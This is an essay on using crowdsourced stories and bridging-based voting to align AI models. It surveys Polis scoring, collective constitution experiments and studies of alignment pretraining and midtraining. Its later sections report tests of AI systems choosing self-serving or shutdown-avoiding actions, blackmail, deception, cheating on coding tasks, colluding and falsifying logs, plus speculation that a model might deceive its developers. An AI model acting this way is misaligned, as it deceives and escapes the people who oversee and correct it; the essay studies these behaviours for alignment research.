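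A speaker in a transcript on SayIt describes an even stricter rule from Taiwan's use of Polis. With two groups, a statement needs at least as many supporters as there are people in the larger group plus half of the smaller one. For 80 farmers and 20 harbour workers, that is 90 of the 100 people, and only the statement about the seat by the fire would pass.

Such strictness makes sense for a law that will bind both groups, but less for a record of how one group treats its guests, since the farmers shouldn't need permission from the people at the harbour to describe their own suppers.

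The formula can also fail in less obvious ways, such as favouring a comment that most of one group rejected. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and two comments with 60 supporters each. The first comment has the support of 60% of each group, and the second has the support of 43% of the larger group and everyone in the smaller one. Without the small corrections, the products are 0.36 and 0.43, so the second comment wins. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a comment by its approval in the least favourable group and would choose the first.

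A more serious fault is that the rankings depend on a single division of people into groups. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to approval votes collected during the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% of the voters approved, came 11th out of 12 because of how the software had grouped the voters. The rankings also became noticeably less reliable when voters had judged fewer than half of the items. In the Polis datasets they examined, voters had typically judged about 15%. A story takes much longer to read than a comment, so a story project would probably collect even fewer votes.

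Blair and colleagues propose using each comment to divide people into those who approve it and those who don't, then averaging each comment's score over all these divisions. One version gives a comment credit for every pair of supporters who disagree about other things. Both measures they tested produced rankings that were much less affected by missing votes. For the hospitality stories, this method would reward a story that appealed to people who differ about soup, and also to people who differ about money or religion, without anyone deciding in advance which difference matters.

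A story project can use any of these scores without discarding the stories that score poorly. Stories that score well across groups could form the shared set. A story that one group loves and another dislikes could stay in the collection, labeled with its context and the contributor's group, so the stories of Mara and Ines would both remain. Moral Graph Elicitation instead asks people which of two values is wiser, but it also tends to rank a compromise above both hosts' values.

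### Audrey Tang's case for bridging

In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, argues for bridging, which means looking for positions that people with otherwise opposed views can accept. Tang's main example is Taiwan's response to a wave of scam advertisements in 2024, including one in which an AI-generated version of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, gave investment advice in Mandarin. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random people, and 447 of them, chosen to mirror the population, discussed what to do in groups of ten. Tang reports that new laws had unanimous support in parliament within months and that the advertisements had gone by 2025.

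Tang wants AI developers to work in a similar way, using Community Notes as a model. In this system, volunteers on the social network X write corrections to posts, and a note appears only if people with differing views rate it helpful. Developers could apply the same principle to train an assistant for a particular community by rewarding answers that people on opposing sides find reasonable. Tang argues that a few researchers can't write rules for societies they don't know, just as central moderation teams failed to govern billions of social media posts. Tang also argues that published rules, and answers that cite them, speed up correction, in response to the complaint that public steering is slow.

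The example is impressive, but scams may be an unusually easy subject. Hardly anyone in Taiwan wants to be defrauded, so the 447 people mostly had to agree on how to prevent it. But the valley and the harbour disagree about what a good host does, and rewarding the assistant for answers that both find reasonable could teach it to tell everyone to offer twice, which is neither group's custom. Tang's proposal to tune assistants to the history and norms of one community would reduce this problem if the valley and the harbour each had their own. Bridging would then settle the many disputes that remain within the valley.

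### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The best-documented use of this kind of voting to train a model is an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them for rules an AI chatbot should follow. They excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI, because people unfamiliar with it had struggled with the task in a pilot.

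Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant submissions, which left 275 statements. They then kept the statements with the highest group-informed consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list. The lowest score among those kept was 0.723. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

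*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the result as a kind of majority rule, which is partly fair, but the bar was higher than a simple majority. Polis had found two opinion groups, and each group's estimate had to be at least 0.723 for the two to multiply to that number. People lost out if they were in the minority within either group, and outvoted in both, or if Polis had not recognised their group.

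Anthropic then trained two models, one with the public's principles and the other with its own, and kept everything else the same. It used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle and developers train a model on those judgements.

| Test | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge (MMLU)** | 72.3% | 72.4% |
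| **School mathematics (GSM8K)** | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| **Helpfulness, as rated by people** | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| **Social stereotypes (BBQ)** | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased |

The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's request that the chatbot be accessible to disabled people. The paper reports a barely significant difference in harmlessness, but its table labels the same scores as harmfulness, so it isn't clear which model did better.

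About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, by Huang and colleagues' count, more than Peter and Devlin's account of the project suggests. The public put more weight on impartiality. Oddly, this made the model with the public's principles match every political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points, on a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion polls. Huang and colleagues think the model declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot that keeps out of politics more than one that shares their political opinions, so a model can follow the public's rules and still not be distributionally pluralistic.

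Huang and colleagues find it encouraging that the votes showed little polarisation, but they acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. The project also included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. A collection of stories could help with these conflicts, since a story has to show somebody deciding what to do.

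### OpenAI asks about particular answers

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI started from cases instead, asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge answers to questions on which people disagree. Each participant saw between five and 20 questions, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their rankings in their native language.

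OpenAI compared these judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The comparison depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that there is no objective reading of it.

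The company turned the gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model then checked against people's explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would want an assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

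OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and declined the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The adopted proposals included both clarifications of existing rules and changes of principle. Changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to be adopted. Reviewers asked, for example, whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. These concerns are reasonable, and participants could hardly have weighed them while seeing one conversation at a time. But OpenAI made the final decisions itself, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

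It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work might define several. That would be a step from one shared set of defaults towards a separate set for each group.

Neither company collected stories. Anthropic's participants wrote rules, and OpenAI's judged and explained answers that a model had written.

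### Whose ratings, and on what scale?

Ali and colleagues tested separately how much several such decisions change a trained model. Their American and German participants rated chatbot answers to questions involving gender. The researchers trained seven models in each condition and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the results.

The participants' backgrounds affected their ratings. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' measure. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black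 participants'.

A plausible explanation is that stricter raters produce stricter models, since women saw more toxicity and white participants gave lower ratings. This doesn't show that some groups give better feedback, because emotional awareness was measured with GPT-4o-mini. Its labels matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but nobody asked the Black participants which model they preferred.

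The choice of rating scale mattered about as much. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225, and binary ratings by 0.198. With only two options, a rater who finds an answer slightly rude has to call it either toxic or fine.

Majority voting did worse. Its reduction of 0.158 was little better than the 0.146 from picking one rater's answer at random. Each answer had about three raters, so the majority was often two people. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from, but averaging did nearly as well without that advantage.

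The training algorithm also mattered. When models were trained to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a newer method called GRPO reduced it by only 0.020. A project could consult people carefully and still lose most of the benefit through a technical choice that contributors never hear about.

### Should some contributions be excluded whatever the vote?

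Anton makes his stammering son Jonas repeat a sentence while the guests laugh. Suppose 72 of 80 fathers in the valley and 18 of 20 at the harbour approve and vote for the story. Its group-informed consensus is then 0.77, high enough for inclusion in the constitution that Anthropic tested. The formula protects groups of voters from one another, but it doesn't protect Jonas, who is a child and has no vote.

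This is the best argument for a floor of rights, a set of minimum protections that no contribution may violate, however popular. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an obvious starting point. Anthropic drew on it for its own principles, and Solaiman and Dennison worked from human rights law in PALMS. Sorensen and colleagues allow similar top-down restrictions on which answers count as reasonable, and say developers may not want a model that users can steer towards hate speech.

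Applying the floor takes judgment. The Declaration forbids degrading treatment but doesn't address cases like Anton's, so a reviewer must decide whether what he does is degrading or merely harsh. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can be subjective or arbitrary. Lawyers, ethicists or a company's staff will usually make them, so critics can object that a floor returns the decision to the experts the crowd was supposed to replace. A floor can also expand beyond basic protections, as in PALMS, which started from human rights and ended up with a position on herbal medicine.

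One reply is that experts already make these decisions, but less visibly. Anthropic's researchers removed hateful statements before most participants could vote on them, and OpenAI's reviewers rejected proposals that people had supported. A short written minimum standard would at least let contributors see what is excluded and dispute it. Huang and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel's view that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. Ali and colleagues want expert knowledge to serve democratic inclusion instead of replacing it.

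A panel chosen by lot, like the one in Taiwan, could set the floor with lawyers as advisers, publish a reason for each exclusion and hear appeals. It would need to hear from people who stammer, because a panel of fathers might vote as the fathers in the example did. The floor should stay low enough that nobody can use it against Mara for being pushy.

An excluded contribution could stay in the collection for another purpose. Anton's story, for example, could be kept to show how not to treat a child. But its author meant it as praise, so the organisers would have to ask the author before using it as a warning.

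## Does training on such stories change how an AI system behaves?

Researchers have used stories to change the behaviour of simulated shoppers, agents that play text games, and language models. The changes can be large, but they are usually strongest in situations similar to those in the training material, and later training can weaken or reverse them. The early experiments are dated, but they are simple enough to show each step by which a story changes an agent's behaviour.

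### Buying the medicine instead of stealing it

Quixote, the system that Georgia Tech announced in 2016, uses reinforcement learning. An agent, here a simulated character, tries actions, receives a reward or penalty after each one, and gradually learns which sequence earns the most. In Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl's *Learning from Stories*, the agent lives in a small simulated town and has to bring medicine home. To buy the strong drug, it needs money from the bank and a prescription from the clinic or the doctor. A weaker drug requires only money. The agent can also steal either drug. If it is rewarded only for coming home with medicine, it gains nothing by queuing at the bank, and stealing is quicker.

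Quixote adds rewards for behaving like the people in a set of stories. It first merges the stories into a list of possible plots, using the method developed for Scheherazade. It then arranges the plots as a tree in which every path from the root to a tip is one acceptable way to run the errand. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree and earns a reward whenever it completes one of the next events. Without the tree, the agent could earn unlimited rewards by repeatedly walking in and out of the pharmacy.

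For each event, the agent earns 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that include it. The agent loses one point for any other step. In a simplified example, nine out of ten stories mention paying, so paying earns 9 points. Stealing takes one step, while buying takes two because the agent has to ask the pharmacist first.

| | Stealing | Buying |
|---|---|---|
| **The stories include paying** | −1 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
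| **The stories leave paying out** | −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The agent buys in the first case and steals in the second. The real agent behaved similarly. After 200,000 practice rounds, it collected a prescription, withdrew money and bought the strong drug. If neither the clinic nor the doctor gave it a prescription, it bought the weaker one. But it went back to stealing when Harrison and colleagues deleted the purchase of either drug, or the trip to withdraw money, from the tree. It also stole when software matched the event "buy strong drugs" to both purchasing them and picking them up, unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step.

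Because of the stories, the agent earned more reward for buying than for stealing, but it had not learned that stealing was wrong. This is a problem for crowdsourcing because, as Riedl warned, people leave out what every reader knows. If enough contributors wrote that Leah "picked up her prescription" without mentioning payment, the agent would have little reason to pay.

Harrison and colleagues also asked 83 people to compare recordings of different agents and judge which was more humanlike. In 108 comparisons between Quixote's agent and one that had learned without stories, people chose Quixote's agent 74 times and the other 20 times. When the comparison was with an agent modelled on human players, they chose Quixote's agent 14 times and the other 42 times, with 35 ties. When the clinic failed to provide a prescription, the human players kept looking for one, while Quixote's agent went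 to the bank in between because that was more efficient. The participants did not judge how well the agents had behaved.

The researchers wrote all 213 pharmacy stories themselves. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used crowdsourced stories instead, taking 60 about a bank robbery that Scheherazade's developers had collected on Mechanical Turk. When Harrison and Riedl rewarded the program only for getting the robber out of the bank with the money, he opened the cash register himself and left without dealing with anybody. When they based the rewards on the stories, the robbery followed one of the plots the crowd had described.

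This worked only as well as the software could match sentences to the simulation's 97 actions. When the standard for a match was loose, many plot events counted as complete whenever John showed the teller his gun. Harrison and Riedl acknowledge that most people would find the resulting behaviour unnatural.

The program had therefore learned how to rob a bank by training on the crowd's stories. The researchers intended this because they wanted believable characters for games, but it shows that this kind of training can reproduce whatever contributors describe. Developers who want good conduct have to ask contributors for stories that show it and check that the stories do.

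### Judging a comic and playing a game

In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues used the comic *Goofus & Gallant*, which already separates good conduct from bad. They trained BERT, an early language model, on half of 1,387 texts from the comic to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. BERT then classified 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4% without the training. Twenty people who tried the same task agreed with the comic only 81.8% of the time. Perhaps BERT did better because it had seen almost 700 examples of what the comic's editors approve of.

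The researchers tested whether this knowledge would carry over to other kinds of text, using 555 events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and 445 from science fiction summaries. Without further training, the best classifiers scored 74.1% on *Plotto* and 73.1% on science fiction.

The classifier's published error rates imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have scored just as well. In the science fiction, the more common label covered about 63% of events, so the classifier's 73.1% is a real improvement over that baseline. With some labelled examples from the new texts, the best scores rose to 83.8% and 87.4%.

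Frazier and colleagues say that their classifier reflects American norms. Their test could hardly have revealed this, because the workers who labelled the new texts were also in the United States and the researchers dropped the events they disagreed about. The experiment also tested only how well the models judged behaviour. The researchers suggest that an agent could use such a classifier as a starting point when deciding what to do, but they did not build such an agent in this study.

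Quixote needed dozens of stories about a task, but Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Story Shaping*, used just one. In one of their text games, the player wakes up at home and has to get to work. An ordinary agent heads for the door, since eating breakfast earns no points. The researchers gave theirs a short story about somebody who has a Pop-Tart and a shower before leaving. Software breaks such a story into simple facts, such as ⟨You, DRINK, coffee⟩, and keeps a similar record of what the agent does in the game. The agent's reward at each step is

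r′ = r + α · rˢ + β · rᵉ

Here r is the game's own score, rˢ rises with the number of new facts that match the story, and rᵉ rewards exploration. The constants α and β weight the last two. A different story produces a different character, and Peng and colleagues report that their agents adapted to the characters in the stories. The story can also mention things that aren't in the game, such as a cup of coffee, because the agent earns no reward for them.

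This flexibility has a drawback, because the record of facts leaves out the order of events. Suppose an agent played the host in Mara's story. The first offer of soup would match ⟨Mara, OFFER, soup⟩ and earn a reward. A second offer would add no new fact, so it would earn no reward, and the agent could behave more like Ines. A single story is enough to teach a routine, but this method would not teach what the valley farmer was trying to explain.

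### Fifteen million documents about AI

Today's language models learn directly from text in pretraining and midtraining, so they don't need software to turn stories into points. *Alignment Pretraining* provides the main evidence that learning this way can change behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied only what the training text contained about AI.

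They first had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 test questions based on material about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the goals its developers specified or, secretly, to the system's own goals. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

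For 2,671 of the questions, other language models then wrote nearly 15 million documents about AI systems in similar situations. These included research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots. For each question, the AI chose the aligned action in about 2,800 documents and the other action in about as many. Each document explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, which makes it a little like a story with a value definition attached.

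The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more, each on ordinary text plus one kind of document, which made up about 1% of the total. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so those questions tested whether the effect extended to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
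|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most discussion of AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Misaligned documents added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Aligned documents added** | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. This is encouraging for a story project, which can add to a model's training text but has little control over the rest of it. The effect also carried over to questions without matching documents, although these still involved AI systems in high-stakes situations and had the same two-option format.

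The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When they also gave the models a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap between the two was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 afterwards, so most of it remained. Training on the aligned documents lowered average performance on seven standard tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

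After post-training, the model that had learned from the misaligned documents unexpectedly chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. If so, a story's topic may sometimes affect a model's behaviour more than the story's moral does.

### Further from the training documents

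OpenAI tested this in a model the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. Its researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy got neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning through reinforcement learning, without safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

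On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The differences mostly disappeared on seven conversational tests, which covered deception, harmful advice and willingness to blackmail someone, among other things. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of these tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set.

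The last set of tests measured what the three copies did when carrying out tasks, such as whether they would cheat on impossible programming problems. Their average scores did not differ significantly. The aligned copy was the best on two tests, which involved colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but the worst on another.

OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes helped more. They suggest that both kinds of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behavior more easily in later training. That would be a problem for anyone collecting stories to teach a particular value. If a story about an honest assistant has the same effect as one about a dishonest assistant, then Mara's and Ines's stories might only make hospitality more prominent to the model.

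These results are preliminary. OpenAI used only one collection of documents, did not mix it with other text, and acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The researchers suggest trying direct demonstrations of good behaviour and inserting the documents earlier in training.

### A charter for trading ships

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of what midtraining can and can't do. They trained models with 12 billion to more than 100 billion parameters on one million to one billion tokens. The models acted as dispatchers in an invented world, choosing which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

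The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. A model could follow either motive and get every example right. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, after 190 million tokens of midtraining:

| Midtraining documents | Choices that fit the documents | The same, with 2% of examples favouring the other motive |
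|---|---|---|
| **Follow the charter** | 90% | 13% |
| **Maximise profit** | 92% | 46% |

When the later examples were ambiguous, the documents determined which motive the model followed. This is encouraging for a story project, since no set of sample conversations can cover every situation. But just 164 conflicting examples reversed the model's preference. They contained either 45,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on which of the researchers' two figures is right, or less than 0.05% of the midtraining text.

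The model that had switched to profit could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. But its choices had changed, and it became less likely to follow the charter the more it had to give up to do so. Organisers who checked their work by asking a model about hospitality could miss such a change. A model might describe the valley's customs accurately and then, when planning a supper for a farmer, treat the guest's first refusal as final.

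Midtraining also did little to fill gaps in fine-tuning. In another experiment, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but showed only five of its seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules in 53% of cases when its midtraining had included the charter, and in 19% when it had not. In a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figure rose only from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues credit earlier 2026 work with first showing that midtraining can improve behaviour the fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate. Their own results support this, but the improvement was too small to rely on.

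The midtraining documents included demonstrations of models following the charter. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations for the two missing rules with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models. Value definitions are also descriptions, so a collection of definitions alone would probably teach a model less than one that includes stories.

The results also depended on the type of later training. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, another Gemma model that had learned the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than one that had not. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only eight points, and both models mostly chose profit. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the most profitable ship anyway. This is a serious limitation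 because reinforcement learning plays a large part in training today's reasoning models.

The setting was artificial, and Baines and colleagues used a shorter post-training process than a large developer would. They say their methods may not match what leading companies do in private. Their result still fits with PALMS, in which 80 answers were enough to change GPT-3. A few examples late in training can have more effect than much more text earlier. Placing the stories only in midtraining would therefore be risky. A project could also turn some of them into sample conversations for post-training, and ask the developer to check that its other examples don't contradict them.

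### Would a model see through the stories?

The documents in these studies were fiction that language models had written to order. Variengien (2026), in *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that a capable model may detect this. Nothing else in its training text refers to the events in these documents, and language models are good at inferring where a text comes from. Some evidence also suggests that models learn differently from reliable and unreliable documents. A model might therefore give less weight to these stories than to the rest of its training text.

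Variengien worries more about how a model might interpret the attempt. In a familiar plot, parents raise a child with a false picture of the world, and the child rebels after finding out. A model that recognised itself in this plot might distrust its developers and deceive them. On this view, the method could work well in moderately capable models but fail in more capable ones, in ways that are hard to notice.

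Variengien calls the argument speculative, and commenters identify weak points in it. One cites 2025 research in which telling a model that a document came from an unreliable source barely changed what it learned. Another points out that a model would have to recognise the stories early in training or remember them in detail later. By then it would have seen synthetic text made for many other purposes, so it would have no obvious reason to resent these stories in particular. Both recommend telling the model what the stories are for.

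Variengien supports this last idea and concedes that the evidence for the argument is weak, but replies that the earlier research used far less text. It used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the collection for *Alignment Pretraining*. The earlier research also found that beliefs planted this way are fragile when they contradict basic facts about the world. Nobody has shown that a model resents its training text, but it is harder to rule out that a model would discount some of that text.

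Crowdsourced stories would have an advantage here if their origin were disclosed accurately. The record for Mara's story lists the value, the context and the contributor's group, so there would be no deception for a model to detect. Real people would also have written the story, and other texts may mention the customs it describes. But if a company asked a crowd for a million stories about flawless AI assistants, the result would be almost as artificial as the synthetic documents. The advantage would also shrink if many contributors secretly used a chatbot.

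### From AI characters to Mara

These experiments directly support one part of the case for crowd stories, that ordinary prose added late in a model's training can change which action the model chooses. The text doesn't have to look like a conversation with an assistant. In the stress tests, showing an action worked better than describing it. The effect also seems strongest in situations close to those in the documents, which is a reason to collect stories about situations an assistant will face.

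The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* used documents about AI systems and tested models in the role of an AI system, so they do not show that stories about people change how an assistant behaves. A model may learn from Mara's story how hosts in the valley treat their guests without applying this to its own behavior. It would then write better fiction about the valley but give the same advice as before.

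There is a little evidence from stories about people. Leteno and colleagues found that training a Mistral model on a small part of the French version of *Moral Stories* was enough to change its preferences. But they trained it on explicit preferences, not running text, and measured only which action it favoured in the same kind of story. They did not test whether it treated users differently.

We also don't know what happens when the stories disagree. All the documents in each training run for *Alignment Pretraining* favoured the same kind of behaviour, whereas a crowd's stories would favour many kinds. Baines and colleagues came closest to testing this when they fine-tuned models on a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. This weakened whichever motive a model had learned in midtraining. The examples didn't show when each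 motive applied, as the context in a crowd record is supposed to. Without that context, Mara's and Ines's stories might just weaken each other's effects.

The crowdsourced stories would also supply much less text. If each has about 300 tokens, the 64,800 stories in the earlier estimate contain about 19 million tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of documents in midtraining alone. Matching that would take roughly 1.7 million stories, which would cost about $4.2 million at the $2.50 apiece estimated for *Moral Stories*. Few communities could afford this, though a large company could. Communities might need fewer stories if they had a model write variations on them or used some in fine-tuning, where small numbers of examples have had large effects.

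### A comparison that would settle more

No published experiment appears to have compared training a language model on stories written by people from several groups with training one on synthetic stories. To make this comparison, researchers could train six copies of one base model on different text, then give them all the same post-training.

| Copy | Who writes the text | Who acts in it |
|---|---|---|
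| **1** | Contributors from several groups | People |
| **2** | A language model, using the contributors' definitions and contexts | People |
| **3** | A language model, using only the names of the values | People |
| **4** | Contributors from several groups | AI assistants |
| **5** | A language model, using the contributors' definitions and contexts | AI assistants |
| **6** | Ordinary web text | No particular characters |

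Comparing the first two copies would show whether human storytelling adds anything once a model has the contributors' definitions. The third would show how much the definitions contribute. Comparing the first and fourth would test whether lessons from stories about people carry over to an assistant, and the sixth would show what extra training does by itself. The stories should cover the same situations and be the same length, and the researchers should screen the human-written ones for chatbot text.

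They could also run a version with equal budgets instead of equal lengths. The $162,000 that would buy 64,800 crowd stories would pay for about 1.2 billion synthetic fables at the price Nadăș and colleagues reported. This version would be a harder test for the crowd stories and more relevant to a developer choosing between the two.

Members of each group would then rate the six models' answers to questions about new situations, without knowing which model had produced them. To find out how many answers they need, the researchers can use a standard approximation:

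n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of answers per model, p is the share of answers that people approve of, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If people approve of about half the answers, each model needs 392 answers to detect a difference of ten percentage points and 1,568 to detect a difference of five. These numbers apply to each group separately, because an average over everybody could hide a rise in approval among the farmers and a fall among the harbour workers. The researchers should also train each copy more than once, in case one does well by luck.

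Researchers should test the models on tasks as well as questions, because the dispatcher models endorsed a charter they no longer followed. For example, the assistant could arrange a supper by exchanging messages with the guests. One guest would write that he has already eaten, and the researchers would see whether the assistant asks again. They could set the same task in the valley and at the harbour to check that the assistant doesn't apply one group's custom to the other, and repeat it after reinforcement learning and after fine-tuning with a few contrary examples.

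Training a model from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but this comparison could start from an existing open-weight model and need much less time. Collecting the stories would probably cost more than the training. If the second copy did as well as the first, later projects could avoid much of the collection cost by asking people for definitions and contexts, having a model write most of the stories, and paying contributors to correct them.
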